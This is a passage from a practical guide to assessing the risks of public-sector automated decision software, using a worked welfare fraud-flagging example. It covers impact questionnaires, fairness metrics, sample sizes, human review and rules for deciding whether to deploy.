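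Vendors often refuse to disclose details of their systems, citing trade secrets. That is a better reason for withholding source code than for withholding a list of inputs or known failures, which the office needs more than the code. The vendor can let a reviewer read the truly secret parts under a confidentiality agreement.

When Canadian federal departments license proprietary software, they must keep the government's right to access and test the system and to authorise outsiders to audit it. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, as amended in 2023, sets this requirement, and the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of the next amendment, kept it. The rights apply where access is necessary for a specific audit, investigation, examination or legal proceeding. A vendor could argue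 that a routine impact assessment is none of these, so a buyer who copies the clause should add "impact assessments and their updates" to the list.

If the vendor still refuses, the office can learn a good deal without its help. It can submit pairs of made-up applications that differ in one fact, such as the postcode, and compare the scores. It can also ask other customers about the system, and it may be able to get test results from those that are public bodies through a freedom of information request.

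The assessment should state what remains unknown and how the office has responded. For example, the office could write: "On 3 March the vendor refused to disclose whether postcode affects the score. Changing the postcode moved the score by more than ten points in 62 of 400 test pairs. We have asked the vendor to remove postcode and will not launch until we have repeated the test." Writing only "The vendor has assured us that the model is fair" would hide what the office does not know.

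### Who is affected

If a benefits office's impact assessment lists only "benefit applicants" as affected, it will miss many of the people the software can hurt. When an applicant is wrongly flagged, their children depend on the same payment, their landlord is owed rent, and a former employer may have to find old payslips. Some eligible people never apply because a neighbour was investigated. None of these people use the system, and most don't appear in its data.

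The team can find the people affected by following one score that is wrongly high through the following weeks and noting everyone who has to do something, or go without something, as a result. It should then do the same for a score that is wrongly low. An applicant who has accidentally claimed too little may lose money for years because nobody opens her file.

The assessment should give a rough size for each group and describe the circumstances that make an error worse for its members. An entry might read: "About 4,500 applicants a year are seasonal workers. Many have had several employers and cannot get payslips quickly. About 40% have children at home." The Government of Canada advises departments to collect information on their clients' demographics and needs, and on the barriers they may face. Employment and Social Development Canada answered "No" when asked whether its clients were particularly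 vulnerable. That is hard to accept without an explanation, since many people who claim employment insurance have recently lost their wages.

### Benefits and harms

A benefit entry should identify who gains, by how much and how the office will know. "Faster service for citizens" does none of this. A better entry would be "We expect the median wait for a first payment to fall from 24 days to 17, because investigators will check half as many applications. Applicants with a high score will wait longer than now." It is better partly because it shows that not everyone gains. Employment and Social Development Canada, by contrast, answered "No trade-offs" to a question about trade-offs between clients' interests and the programme's objectives.

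In harm entries, teams often describe a property of the software instead of its effect on people. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) summarises work by Jacob Metcalf and colleagues, who argue that the impacts in an assessment need to represent real harms as closely as possible. An entry such as "risk of bias" or "reduced accuracy for some groups" is therefore incomplete, and the team needs to add how the error would affect someone's life.

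The welfare office could describe the harm to an individual this way: "A wrong flag leads to a request for documents. If the applicant cannot supply them in 14 days, payment stops for three weeks on average. Some applicants will fall behind on rent." This harm is material, meaning physical or financial. Ferrigno and colleagues also include immaterial harms, such as damage to privacy, mental health and social equality. Here these would include the shame of being investigated, which an applicant may feel even if the payments never stop.

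Harm to a group is more than the sum of the harms to its members. If the software flags seasonal workers three times as often as others, each flagged worker may think she was unlucky, but the group bears most of the burden of catching errors that everyone makes. Harm to society is harder to trace to single cases. Eligible people might stop applying, or the office might stop noticing kinds of fraud that the software never flags.

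The best harm entry in the Canadian employment insurance assessment clearly describes how a claimant could lose money. The department reports that the model identifies claims with no change in benefits at a rate of 90%, and that in the worst case, the model would classify a claim as unchanged when the claimant should receive a higher benefit. But the department rates the effect on people's economic interests as "little to no impact" without estimating how many claimants would lose money or how much.

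### Safeguards, oversight and appeal

Mantelero argues that an assessor who outlines the rights at stake and proposes measures also needs evidence that those measures would reduce the risk. By that standard, "a human reviews every case and applicants can appeal" is worth very little, because the reviewer may have only six minutes per case and applicants may not know there is anything to appeal.

The office could link each safeguard to the harm it should reduce: "Payments continue for 28 days while we check, because most applicants who lost payments last year eventually sent valid documents. Investigators read the application before they see the score. An officer who did not handle the case decides appeals within ten days. Applicants can appeal by phone." The office should also record the staff and money each safeguard needs, because safeguards without them tend to lapse.

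Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires the deployer to describe the measures it will take if the risks "materialise". Mantelero argues that a risk materialises when the deployer designs the use that creates it, so the duty to act starts then, not only after somebody has suffered harm. His example is a public body that plans a chatbot to give information on family law. The risk of wrong or incomplete advice exists as soon as the body plans to use the chatbot, and the body must reduce that risk before anyone relies on an answer. Complaints procedures and compensation are for the risk that remains.

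Canada's employment insurance model shows how a safeguard can miss the people it is meant to protect. If a claimant inquires about her file, an officer does the recalculation. But a claimant who has heard nothing has no reason to inquire, even if her benefit should have gone up. Only the random spot checks could help her, and the assessment does not state how many are done.

### Consulting people so that they can change the design

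The law does little to make organisations consult anyone. The European Parliament wanted deployers, except small firms, to involve representatives of the people affected, equality bodies and consumer agencies, and to give them six weeks to respond. The final AI Act dropped this duty, although Ferrigno and colleagues still describe the six weeks as part of the assessment. Mantelero considers even the Parliament's version rather limited, because it did not define what information the participants would get. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, describes the assessment in the final Act as a self-assessment with few procedural requirements.

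In Canada, consultation accounts for at most 10 of the 77 points that a department can earn for reducing risks. Employment and Social Development Canada consulted its own lawyers, policy staff, data staff, communications staff and privacy office, but nobody outside government.

Consultation can only change a design that is still open, so the welfare office needs to talk to people before it signs the contract and ask about choices it is prepared to change. Applicants don't need to understand the model to have useful views on whether payments should continue during a check, which documents the office should accept, how the letter should read, or which facts about them a score should use. A general question like "How do you feel about AI in public services?" will produce opinions the office can't do much with.

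The office should find people who were wrongly investigated, and advice workers who have helped many of them. It should also look for people who were eligible but did not apply, because a survey of current applicants would miss them. It should pay participants for their time and provide interpreters. Otherwise, it will mostly hear from people who have free time during the day and speak English well.

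A usable record of consultation connects what people said to what the office did: "Eleven of the 16 participants could not get payslips from a former employer within 14 days. We now allow 28 days and accept bank statements. Nine asked us to stop using the number of past jobs. We declined, because without it the software missed many more errors, and we sent them our test results." By contrast, "We held a workshop with stakeholders, who broadly welcomed the project" shows only that a meeting took place. Canada similarly encourages departments to publish a response to peer review that lists the changes they will make or their reasons for rejecting a recommendation. Publishing the reasons lets people who objected check whether they are sound.

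### Rating severity and likelihood

Once the team has listed the harms, it has to decide which matter most, based on their severity and likelihood. Severity depends on how badly the harm affects one person (its scale), how many people it affects, and how reversible it is. Likelihood is the chance that the harm will happen, given the safeguards in place.

The assessment should show the three severity factors separately, because a harm can rate high on one and low on another. A confusing letter might annoy 5,000 people for ten minutes each, while a stopped payment might cause 12 families to lose their homes. Repaying the missing money later does not reverse an eviction, so a harm that looks financial and temporary can turn out to be permanent. Three weeks without payment are also much worse for a family with no savings, and a rating based on the average applicant would miss this.

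The office should express likelihood as the number of times a year it expects the harm to happen. Even a harm that affects only one application in 1,000 will happen about once a week if the office receives 200 applications each working day, or about 50,000 a year. The office should base its estimate on tests and past cases where it has them, and give a range where it is guessing.

Many organisations rate severity and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. This is quick, but the ratings only indicate order, so a severity of 4 isn't twice as bad as a severity of 2. Multiplying also gives a near-certain nuisance (1 × 5) the same score as a rare disaster (5 × 1). A team that uses such a grid should at least require individual attention for the most severe harms, however unlikely they are.

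Canada's questionnaire, in the version that Employment and Social Development Canada used, did not separate the severity of a harm from its likelihood. The department had to rate what the impact on people's rights, health or economic interests "will likely be", from little to very high. An assessor who believed that a harm would be serious but rare had no obvious way to record that.

### How Canada's questionnaire turns answers into a level

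The Government of Canada's current version has 65 questions about risk and 41 about safeguards. Each answer is worth a fixed number of points, and the risk points add up to a raw impact score of at most 169.

| Area of risk | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact on people and the environment | 20 | 52 |
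| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

The tool scores safeguards separately, with a maximum mitigation score of 77. It deducts 15% from the raw impact score only if a department earns at least 80% of these points (62 or more). The final score, as a percentage of the maximum impact score, places the system in one of four levels.

If the welfare software scored 95 of the 169 raw points (56%), it would be at Level III, or "high impact". With 62 mitigation points, a deduction would lower the score to 80.75 (48%), which is Level II, or "moderate impact". With 61 points it would stay at Level III, so one more "yes" about safeguards could change the level. The deduction changes the level only for systems slightly above a boundary. A system with 70% of the raw points would stay at Level III even if it earned every mitigation point.

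The level determines what the department has to do next. In the table, the scores and the number of expert reviewers come from the Government of Canada's current guidance, and the other requirements come from the government's 2024 draft. The government amended the directive in June 2025, so a department should check the requirements from the draft against the text in force.

| Level | Score | Expert reviewers | Explanation | Final decision | Approval |
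|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None | General, published online | The system may decide | Assistant deputy minister |
| II | 26–50% | At least one | Also an individual one for anyone refused a benefit | The system may decide | Assistant deputy minister |
| III | 51–75% | At least one | As for Level II | A person must decide | Deputy head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | At least two | As for Level II | A person must decide | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

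The draft also required public notice at every level, whereas the 2023 directive required none at Level I. In the welfare example, whether a person has to make the final decision would depend on that one extra "yes".

Under these weights, a system with the highest possible score for both the decision and its impact would get 60 points from those two areas, or 36% of the maximum. If it scored nothing elsewhere, it would be at Level II. Few real systems would score nothing on data or design, but the tool would still underrate the risk of simple software that uses little personal data and can do a great deal of damage.

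Missing information also lowers the score, because the government tells departments to select the lowest-scoring option if they do not know an answer. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, where the department gets no credit, but incautious for questions about risk. A vendor that refuses to explain its algorithm could help its customer get a lower level.

### Rating each right separately

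Mantelero's method for the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) has three stages. The deployer first plans the assessment, describes the system and its setting, and identifies the rights at risk. It then analyses how serious the risk to each right is. Finally, it chooses measures to prevent or reduce the risks and tests whether they work. The deployer does not average the effects on different rights, so a low risk to one right cannot offset a high risk to another.

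The welfare office might find a low risk to privacy, because it encrypts the data and few people can see it. It might also find a medium risk of discrimination and a high risk to the right to social assistance, because payments can stop. The average of the three is "medium", which doesn't describe the applicants' problems well. Better encryption would improve the average without helping a family left without money for three weeks. Under Mantelero's method, the high rating stays until the office addresses the risk of stopped payments.

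This method can use questionnaires, mainly in the first stage. Mantelero mentions a Dutch government model that combines a long list of questions with a comparison of alternative scenarios. But he doubts that a questionnaire alone, especially an automated one, can capture the circumstances of a particular use. This criticism also applies to Article 27, for which the EU plans both a questionnaire and an automated version.

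Ferrigno and colleagues point out that rights often conflict, so the method leaves the assessor with a harder decision at the end. For instance, the office may need data on ethnicity to detect discrimination, but collecting them reduces privacy. They propose a proportionality test, which asks whether the gain for one right justifies the loss to the other, and they would reopen the conclusion when new facts arrive. They also admit that companies, especially small ones, may be unprepared for this reasoning. Unlike filling in a points-based form, which a clerk can do, weighing privacy against equality takes someone with legal training and enough authority to defend the answer.

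Separate ratings for each right are better for deciding about a single system, because they show which harm needs fixing. But they are awkward to sort when a ministry with 300 systems must choose which to examine first. The ministry could sort the systems by their worst rating, which would be simple and would avoid hiding a severe harm in an average.

### Do scores invite false precision and gaming?

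Critics can fairly object that a score out of 169 looks like a measurement but is a sum of opinions. Nobody has measured how many points a loss of dignity should add compared with a connection to another IT system. In the employment insurance assessment, "little to no impact" on equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy added one point, while connecting to other IT systems added four. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that the Canadian officials in charge of the assessment call it a work in progress and have revised its scoring, so scores from different versions may not be comparable.

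The tool would also be easy to game. The start page of an older version, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, displays the score and invites departments to use the questionnaire as often as they need. Repeated use lets a team see how a safer design would change its level. But a team could also keep the design and change the answers until a Level III system became Level II. Because the answers stay on the user's own computer, nobody would see the earlier attempts. This does not show that any department has cheated.

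Judgements without scores have the same weaknesses as scored ones, but the weaknesses are harder to spot. A department that wrote three pages about "limited and manageable effects" would have made the same judgement as one that ticked "little to no impact", but a critic would struggle to find it. Canadian departments have to publish their final results, and the employment insurance results include the points for each answer. Anyone can therefore see that the department gave a possible loss of benefits the lowest impact rating, and can argue that this was wrong. The World Privacy Forum's report, republished by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, includes an interview with an immigration and refugee lawyer who uses these published results to understand systems that affect clients' cases.

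The reasons given for an impact rating are useful only if they are specific enough to dispute. Employment and Social Development Canada used the same paragraph about its backlog to justify its ratings for rights, for dignity and privacy, and for how long the effects would last. That paragraph explains why the department wants the model but doesn't support any of the three ratings. The scores made this problem easy to spot but didn't prevent it, and the assessment still came out at Level I.

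Outside reviewers are supposed to catch such answers. The Government of Canada tells them to check the responses against the evidence first, and to continue only after the department has dealt with any discrepancies. But only systems at Level II or above get a reviewer, so a department that underrates its system enough to reach Level I also avoids the review that would have caught the problem. Reviewing a random sample of Level I assessments would close much of this gap at little cost.

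## Testing for errors and unequal treatment, with a worked example

To estimate how likely each harm is, the welfare office needs to know how often the software is wrong, whether it is wrong more often about some groups, and how it compares with the process it would replace. The office also needs to know what staff do with the output, because an investigator can catch a wrong flag or act on it. The arithmetic is mostly simple, and most of the effort usually goes into finding out which applications were actually incorrect.

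### Four measures

The welfare office's software flags an application when the score is above a cut-off. An application counts as incorrect if the amount claimed is wrong, whatever the applicant intended. The assessment needs at least these measures, for everyone together and for each group:

- recall, the share of incorrect applications that the software flags
- precision, the share of flagged applications that are incorrect
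- the false positive rate, the share of correct applications that the software flags anyway
- the selection-rate ratio, which is the share of one group that gets the favourable outcome, divided by the share in the group that gets it most often.

People often confuse precision with the false positive rate because both depend on the number of wrong flags. Precision, the share of flagged files that are worth investigating, matters most to the investigator, while the false positive rate matters most to an applicant who has done nothing wrong, because it is their chance of being investigated.

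Vendors often quote accuracy, the share of all applications that the software classifies correctly. Accuracy is nearly useless when few applications are incorrect. If 5% of applications are incorrect, software that never flags an application is still 95% accurate.

### The welfare office's first year

In the first year, the office runs the software on 20,000 applications without showing investigators the flags. Of these, 15,000 come from group A and 5,000 from group B, which might be two ethnic groups. In each group, 5% of the applications are incorrect. All the figures are invented, and they assume for now that somebody has checked every application thoroughly, which no real office could afford.

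| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 15,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Incorrect applications | 750 | 250 | 1,000 |
| Correct applications | 14,250 | 4,750 | 19,000 |
| Flagged | 1,500 | 750 | 2,250 |
| Rightly flagged | 450 | 150 | 600 |
| Wrongly flagged | 1,050 | 600 | 1,650 |
| Missed | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Recall | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Precision | 30% | 20% | 27% |
| False positive rate | 7.4% | 12.6% | 8.7% |

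The software has the same recall for both groups, finding 60% of the incorrect applications in each. But it is 1.71 times as likely to flag a correct application from group B as one from group A. It flags 600 correct applications from B, and at A's false positive rate it would flag 350. The difference would mean about 250 extra needless investigations in B, the smaller group.

Before the test, the office decided that neither group's false positive rate should be more than 1.25 times the other's. This figure is illustrative, and another office could defend a stricter or looser one. An office should set the limit before it sees the results, because a team that has spent a year on the project can easily convince itself that 1.71 is close enough. With a ratio of 1.71, the software fails. To pass without changing anything for A, it would have to cut the wrong flags in B from 600 to 437.

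The office could also pass by treating group A worse. If the software wrongly flagged another 390 people in A, the ratio would fall to 1.25 and nobody in B would be better off. So there should be a limit on the false positive rate itself as well as on the ratio.

### Comparison with the old process

While the software ran in the background, investigators went on choosing files from the same 20,000 applications by experience. Suppose they also opened 2,250.

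| | Investigators | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect applications found | 360 | 600 |
| Needless investigations in A | 1,340 | 1,050 |
| Needless investigations in B | 550 | 600 |
| False positive rate in A | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| False positive rate in B | 11.6% | 12.6% |
| Ratio of the rates | 1.23 | 1.71 |

With the same number of investigations, the software finds two-thirds more errors, and 240 fewer applicants who made no errors are investigated. A manager could fairly call this a large improvement, but the entire reduction is in group A, while group B gets 50 more needless investigations than before. An assessment that compared only the totals would not show this difference, and one that reported only the ratio would not show that the old process found fewer errors and was also unequal.

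*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for evaluating AI systems, similarly measures the additional harm from AI against a stated baseline. The baseline has to be what the office does now. Comparing the software with an ideal investigator would make it look worse than it is, and comparing it with no checks at all would make it look better at finding errors.

### The four-fifths rule and its limits

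US employers have long used a simpler test that doesn't require them to know who was wrongly rejected. Under the four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally treat a selection-rate ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact (a substantial disadvantage to a group from a hiring procedure). The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other agencies adopted the rule in 1978, in guidelines on employee selection. In an example from the EEOC's *Questions & Answers*, an employer hires 48 of 80 white applicants (60%) and 12 of 40 Black applicants (30%). The ratio is 0.5, which is evidence of adverse impact under the rule. New York City's bias audit law for hiring tools also uses selection-rate ratios.

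For the welfare office, the favourable outcome is not being flagged, which is the result for 90% of group A and 85% of group B. The ratio is 0.94, so the software passes easily. If the office compares the flagged shares instead, A's 10% is only two-thirds of B's 15%. The rule works poorly when the bad outcome is rare, because the shares of each group that avoid it are both large and their ratio is always close to 1.

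In an EEOC example, a ban on applicants with an arrest record disqualifies 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of other white applicants. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, so their ratio passes. But Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified, and the agencies would still find adverse impact because the figures come from a large national sample.

Small numbers cause the opposite problem. If an employer picks three of 20 men and one of ten women, the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.67, but picking one more woman in place of a man would give women the higher rate. The agencies would not act on that ratio without more evidence, such as selection rates over a longer period. *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule*, an early statistical study, found that the rule can lead to large errors, both by indicating a disadvantage where there is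 none and by missing a real one.

A ratio for a whole company or vendor can also hide differences within it. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examined data from pymetrics, a vendor of hiring software. The software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. That ratio of 0.90 passes, as did the ratios for every other racial group. But the software serves many employers, and the study argues for testing each position separately because people apply to particular positions. The welfare office should likewise test each district and type of benefit where there are enough cases.

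Researchers disagree about how much legal weight the rule has. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) calls it the dominant US legal test for adverse impact, while *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) rejects that reading. The agencies' own explanation supports the second view. They call the rule a "rule of thumb" that draws their attention to serious discrepancies and do not intend it as a legal definition.

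The rule may not last in its present form. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a US Justice Department opinion from June, concludes that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers to make decisions by race to avoid liability for unequal results. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported that the EEOC planned to rescind the guidelines' interpretive parts in November 2026, with effect from January 2027, though no final rule seems to have appeared by early December. The article adds that Title VII, the federal law against job discrimination, still covers practices with a disparate impact, and that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce it.

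The guidelines concern employment and never applied to welfare payments. The relevant federal law for those payments is often Title VI, which covers programmes that receive federal money. The Justice Department rescinded parts of its Title VI rules in December 2025, saying that Title VI prohibits only intentional discrimination.

An office can still measure its errors by group, and the Office of Legal Counsel itself accepts statistics as one kind of evidence of intentional discrimination. Its objection is stronger against some remedies than others. Setting a different cut-off for each ethnic group would mean making decisions by ethnicity. But an office that found its software misreading payslips from people with several employers could fix the fault for everybody without making decisions by ethnicity.

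### How many applications to check

No office will fully check 20,000 applications, so the true rates will be uncertain. Suppose that it draws applications at random and checks them until it has 400 correct ones from each group, which takes about 420 per group. If the sample shows the same false positive rates as before, the gap between the groups is 5.3 percentage points. The usual formula for a 95% interval around the gap is:

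gap ± 1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n + b(1 − b)/n)

Here a and b are the two false positive rates and n is the number of correct applications checked in each group. An interval calculated this way would contain the true gap in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. A similar formula gives an interval for the ratio on a logarithmic scale.

| Correct applications checked per group | 95% interval for the gap | 95% interval for the ratio |
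|---|---|---|
| 100 | −3.0 to 13.5 points | 0.72 to 4.07 |
| 400 | 1.1 to 9.4 points | 1.11 to 2.64 |
| 1,600 | 3.2 to 7.3 points | 1.38 to 2.13 |

With 100 per group, the interval includes zero, so the office can't rule out that the software treats both groups alike. But the office would be wrong to report only that it "found no significant bias", because a test with a sample this small would miss a gap this large about three times in four.

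With 400, the office can conclude that there is a gap, but it can't be confident that the ratio exceeds 1.25, because 1.25 lies inside the interval. With 1,600, it can be confident of that too. Showing that a system breaks a limit usually takes more cases than showing that the groups differ at all. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (2023) provides formulas for calculating the sample size in advance and recommends treating the results as rough approximations.

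Numerical settings can also change results near a limit. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) repeated fairness audits of the same models under different numerical settings. In one comparison, the pass-or-fail verdict changed in 6 of the 17 cases where the 95% interval contained the limit, and in none of the 43 where it did not. The comparison was not planned in advance and many of the verdicts share records, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. It is still a good reason to report "unsettled" as a third possible result.

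This problem is worst for small groups. Even some groups that were large enough for the error analysis in *Same Model, Different People* had few relevant cases. One comparison of recall by race, in hospital data, used 43 cases from 38 patients in one group and 31 cases from 24 patients in the other. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) examines smaller groups defined by more than one trait, such as women of one ethnicity. For these groups, a simple comparison could signal unfairness when the interval was too wide to confirm it. For a large group, the same method could miss a difference that the data did support.

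The office should decide before testing how to treat an inconclusive result. If it counts as a pass, the software will nearly always pass for the smallest groups, because they have too few cases to prove anything. It seems fairer to make the office collect more cases, or combine several years of data, before it treats the software as safe for those groups.

### Errors in the files nobody opens

After launch, investigators would open the 2,250 flagged files and find 600 incorrect applications. The office can calculate precision (27%) from these files alone. It can also closely estimate the false positive rate, because it knows how many people applied and nearly all applications are correct. But it can't calculate recall, because the 400 missed errors are in files that nobody opened.

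This can make the software look better than it is. If it stopped detecting a common mistake on the form, investigators would stop finding that mistake, and the monthly report might make it look as if applicants had stopped making it. A vendor's test on old investigations has the same problem, because those records also leave out the unopened files.

The remedy is to check a random sample of the applications that the software did not flag. Of these 17,750 applications, 400 (about 2.3%) are incorrect, so a random sample of 1,000 would turn up about 22 or 23. From that, the office would estimate that the software missed roughly 240 to 560 errors in total, and that its recall was roughly 52% to 72%. This is imprecise, but much better than no estimate. Comparing recall between the two groups would take a larger sample.

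The sample of unflagged files has to be random. If investigators pick the files that look suspicious, they will find more errors, but the office won't be able to estimate how many remain. The people checking the files should not see the scores, because they may count a trivial slip as an error in a flagged file and overlook the same slip in an unflagged one.

Random checks are open to the ethical objection that they put applicants whose claims are correct through an investigation for the sake of statistics. The office can reduce the burden by using records it already has, asking for documents only where those records leave doubt, and continuing payments during the check. Checking 1,000 people lightly would be easier to defend than running the software for years without knowing what it misses.

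### When fairness measures conflict

In the worked example, both groups make errors at the same rate, called the base rate. If the base rates differ, some kinds of equality become impossible to achieve together. The four quantities involved are linked:

false positive rate = recall × (1 − precision)/precision × base rate/(1 − base rate)

If two groups have the same recall and precision but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ unless the software makes no wrong flags or finds no errors.

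Suppose that 10% of applications from group B are incorrect instead of 5%, perhaps because the form handles irregular wages badly. Group A stays as it was. If recall remains 60% in both groups, the office can make one of the other measures equal, with these results for B:

| Measure made equal to A's | Flags in B | Precision in B | False positive rate in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate (7.4%) | 632 | 47% | 7.4% |
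| Precision (30%) | 1,000 | 30% | 15.6% |
| Share flagged (10%) | 500 | 60% | 4.4% |

The precision row shows that 30% of flagged applicants in each group have made an error. But an applicant in B who made no error is more than twice as likely to be flagged as one in A. The same kind of disparity was central to the dispute over the court risk score that ProPublica investigated in 2016. ProPublica objected that Black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely than their white counterparts to get a high score, and the vendor replied that a high score was about equally predictive for both groups. Both claims could be true because the groups' recorded reoffending rates differed.

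The office has to choose among these measures, and it should base its choice on the harm that errors cause. Here the main harm is a needless investigation, which can leave a family without money for weeks, so the false positive rate is the best measure to limit. For software that decides who gets a home visit or extra help, the people it misses may suffer the worst harm, so recall would matter more. Equal shares of flags are harder to justify when the groups actually make errors at different rates, but the office can check whether the shares are equal without investigating anyone.

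Past investigations can't show whether the base rates really differ, because investigators chose whom to check. A random sample can.

### Testing without the model or group data

The worked example uses only applications, flags and the results of checks. An office can therefore measure error rates without seeing the vendor's code, although it will need more access to find out why the rates differ. Pairs of made-up applications can show that postcode changes the score, but not how many real applicants this affects, because a ten-point change alters the outcome only for people near the cut-off.

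Missing group data is a harder problem. The office may not record ethnicity, and the law may restrict how it does so. It could ask the people in its random sample to volunteer their ethnicity, and keep the answers from anyone who decides claims. People who distrust the office are probably the least likely to answer, so it should report how many refused.

An office can also guess each person's group from a postcode or surname. Wrong guesses mix the groups together and usually make the gap look smaller. If guesses based on postcode randomly put 30% of each group in the other one, the ratio in the worked example would drop from 1.71 to 1.20, and the software would appear to meet the 1.25 limit without having changed. The office should first find out how often its guesses are wrong, for instance by checking them against the answers of people who did state their group.

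It can always compare the groups it does know about, such as people with several employers or people who asked for an interpreter. A high false positive rate in any of these groups needs fixing, whatever the ethnicity of the people in it.

An organisation shouldn't benefit from not collecting data. The text of the 1978 guidelines listed in EEOC (2024) allows agencies to infer adverse impact if an employer has failed to keep the required records and a group is underrepresented in the job.

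### What people do with the output

A test on past applications shows which applicants get flagged, but not what happens to them afterwards. Srivastava calculates the expected loss from a failure by multiplying the chance that it happens, the chance that it then leads to harm, and the severity of that harm. In the welfare case, 600 correct applicants in group B are flagged. If a quarter of them lose three weeks of payments, the group loses 450 weeks of payments. If payments continue during the check and only 5% lose three weeks, the group loses 90 weeks, even though the false positive rate is still 12.6%.

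For this reason, Srivastava would test the configured system, including its safeguards and the people who use it, and would count a safeguard only if testing shows that it works. Human reviewers count as a safeguard only if they have the information, time, competence, authority and independence to overrule the software. Srivastava acknowledges that the method as a whole is untested, but these conditions are easy to turn into questions for investigators to ask.

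The share of flags that staff override has to be compared with the share that are wrong. In the office's four-week trial, investigators asked for more documents in 171 of 190 flagged cases, an override rate of 10%. At a precision of 27%, about 51 of the 190 flagged applications would be incorrect. Even if investigators asked for documents in all of those cases, they also asked at least 120 people whose applications were correct. The same override rate would seem sensible if the software's precision were 95%.

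To find out whether the score influences investigators, the office could give two groups the same files and show the score to only one group. If investigators who see a high score ask for more documents from applicants whose applications are correct than the other group does, human review is adding to the harm. The office could also mix some unflagged files into the normal queue without marking them, to test whether investigators still read the application or treat its presence in the queue as proof of a problem.

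### Generative systems in real use

Software that writes text needs a different definition of an error, because more than one output can be correct. Suppose the office uses a language model to summarise applicants' letters for caseworkers. The office could count a summary as wrong if it leaves out or invents a fact that would change the payment. Two people should judge each summary separately, and the office should report how often they disagree. It should also compare the error rate for fluent letters with the rate for letters by people who struggle with written English.

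The system can summarize the same letter differently on different days, so the office needs to run each letter several times, with the prompts and settings that staff will use. Five runs on each of 300 letters show how much the output varies, but they aren't 1,500 independent cases, because the system may fail on the same difficult letter all five times. The sample size for comparing groups is still closer to 300.

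*Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) argues that such tests still miss much of what matters, because people phrase requests differently, work around a tool or stop using it. Schwartz and Waters criticise figures such as an "11% hallucination rate" (hallucinations are statements the model makes up) for not specifying whose questions and what task produced them. They also want to know whether users notice the mistakes or copy them into other documents. The office could test this by planting a wrong rent figure in 40 summaries and counting how many caseworkers check it against the letter before they set a payment. Somebody would need to be ready to correct the file before any money goes out.

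Benchmark scores don't include the time staff spend checking a system's output. If a summary saves a caseworker six minutes but takes five to verify, the office gains one minute. If staff skip the check, the office loses that safeguard. Schwartz and Waters cite a workplace study in which generative AI made work more intense and fragmented instead of freeing up time. They distinguish three kinds of evidence: benchmark results, evidence about a single setting, such as a pilot or an audit, and evidence gathered across many organisations over time. Their own project aims to provide the third kind, so they have an interest in finding the other two inadequate. But an office deciding about its own caseworkers can learn a lot from a careful local pilot, as long as it includes the applicants who are hardest to serve.

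## Reviewing the assessment and deciding whether to deploy, change or stop

After testing, the welfare office still has to decide whether to deploy the software, change it or stop. The software finds two-thirds more errors than investigators do and leads to fewer needless investigations overall, but it fails the office's fairness limit and makes things slightly worse for group B. Before anyone saw the results, the office should have settled who decides, what they can choose and which results lead to which choice.

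### The possible decisions

| Decision | What happens next | Example from the welfare office |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The office uses the system as described, until a set date | The software meets every limit, and the approval lasts 12 months |
| Approve with conditions | The office uses the system within stated limits | Payments must continue during every check |
| Pilot | The office tries the system on a few people for a fixed time, to answer a question | One district uses it for three months to learn how often investigators overrule a flag |
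| Redesign | The team fixes a fault and tests again before launch | The vendor corrects how the software reads payslips from several employers |
| Reject | The office keeps its present process or tries something else | A clearer form prevents most of the errors |
| Withdraw | The office switches off a system already in use | An update doubles the wrong flags in group B |

Conditional approval is the easiest decision to abuse, because a team that wants a launch date will agree to almost any condition. "The team will continue to monitor fairness" does not commit anyone to a specific action. A better condition would be "The head of payments will confirm by 1 June that payments continue during checks. Otherwise, the software will be switched off on 2 June."

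Pilots can also make a system seem safer than it is. Restricting a system to 5% of cases limits how many people it can harm, but as Srivastava points out, it does nothing to block the harm itself. If a family in the pilot district goes three weeks without money, it doesn't help them that other districts aren't taking part. Continuing payments during checks would protect that family.

Rejecting the software can also harm applicants. In the worked example, the old process needlessly investigates 240 more people than the software does, so the file should set out what happens to applicants under each option, including keeping the old process. Redesign looks like the best choice here, since it might keep most of the reduction in needless investigations without making group B worse off.

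### Fixing the rule before the results

A limit on one measure doesn't tell the office what to do when results conflict or are inconclusive. It needs a short rule that covers those cases, for example:

- If either group would face more needless investigations than it does now, redesign or reject.
- If the 95% interval for the ratio of false positive rates lies entirely above 1.25, redesign or reject.
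- If the interval includes 1.25, allow only a pilot in which payments continue during checks.
- If the interval lies entirely below 1.25 and the safeguards worked in tests, approve for 12 months.

Group B would go from 550 needless investigations to 600, so the software fails at the first line.

Unless the team sets a rule before it sees the results, it can make a reasonable argument for launching on almost any result. If the ratio is bad, the team can point to the 240 people spared. If the software had found fewer errors but treated the groups equally, the team could have pointed to fairness. Either argument might be right, but the team would have chosen it after seeing the numbers.

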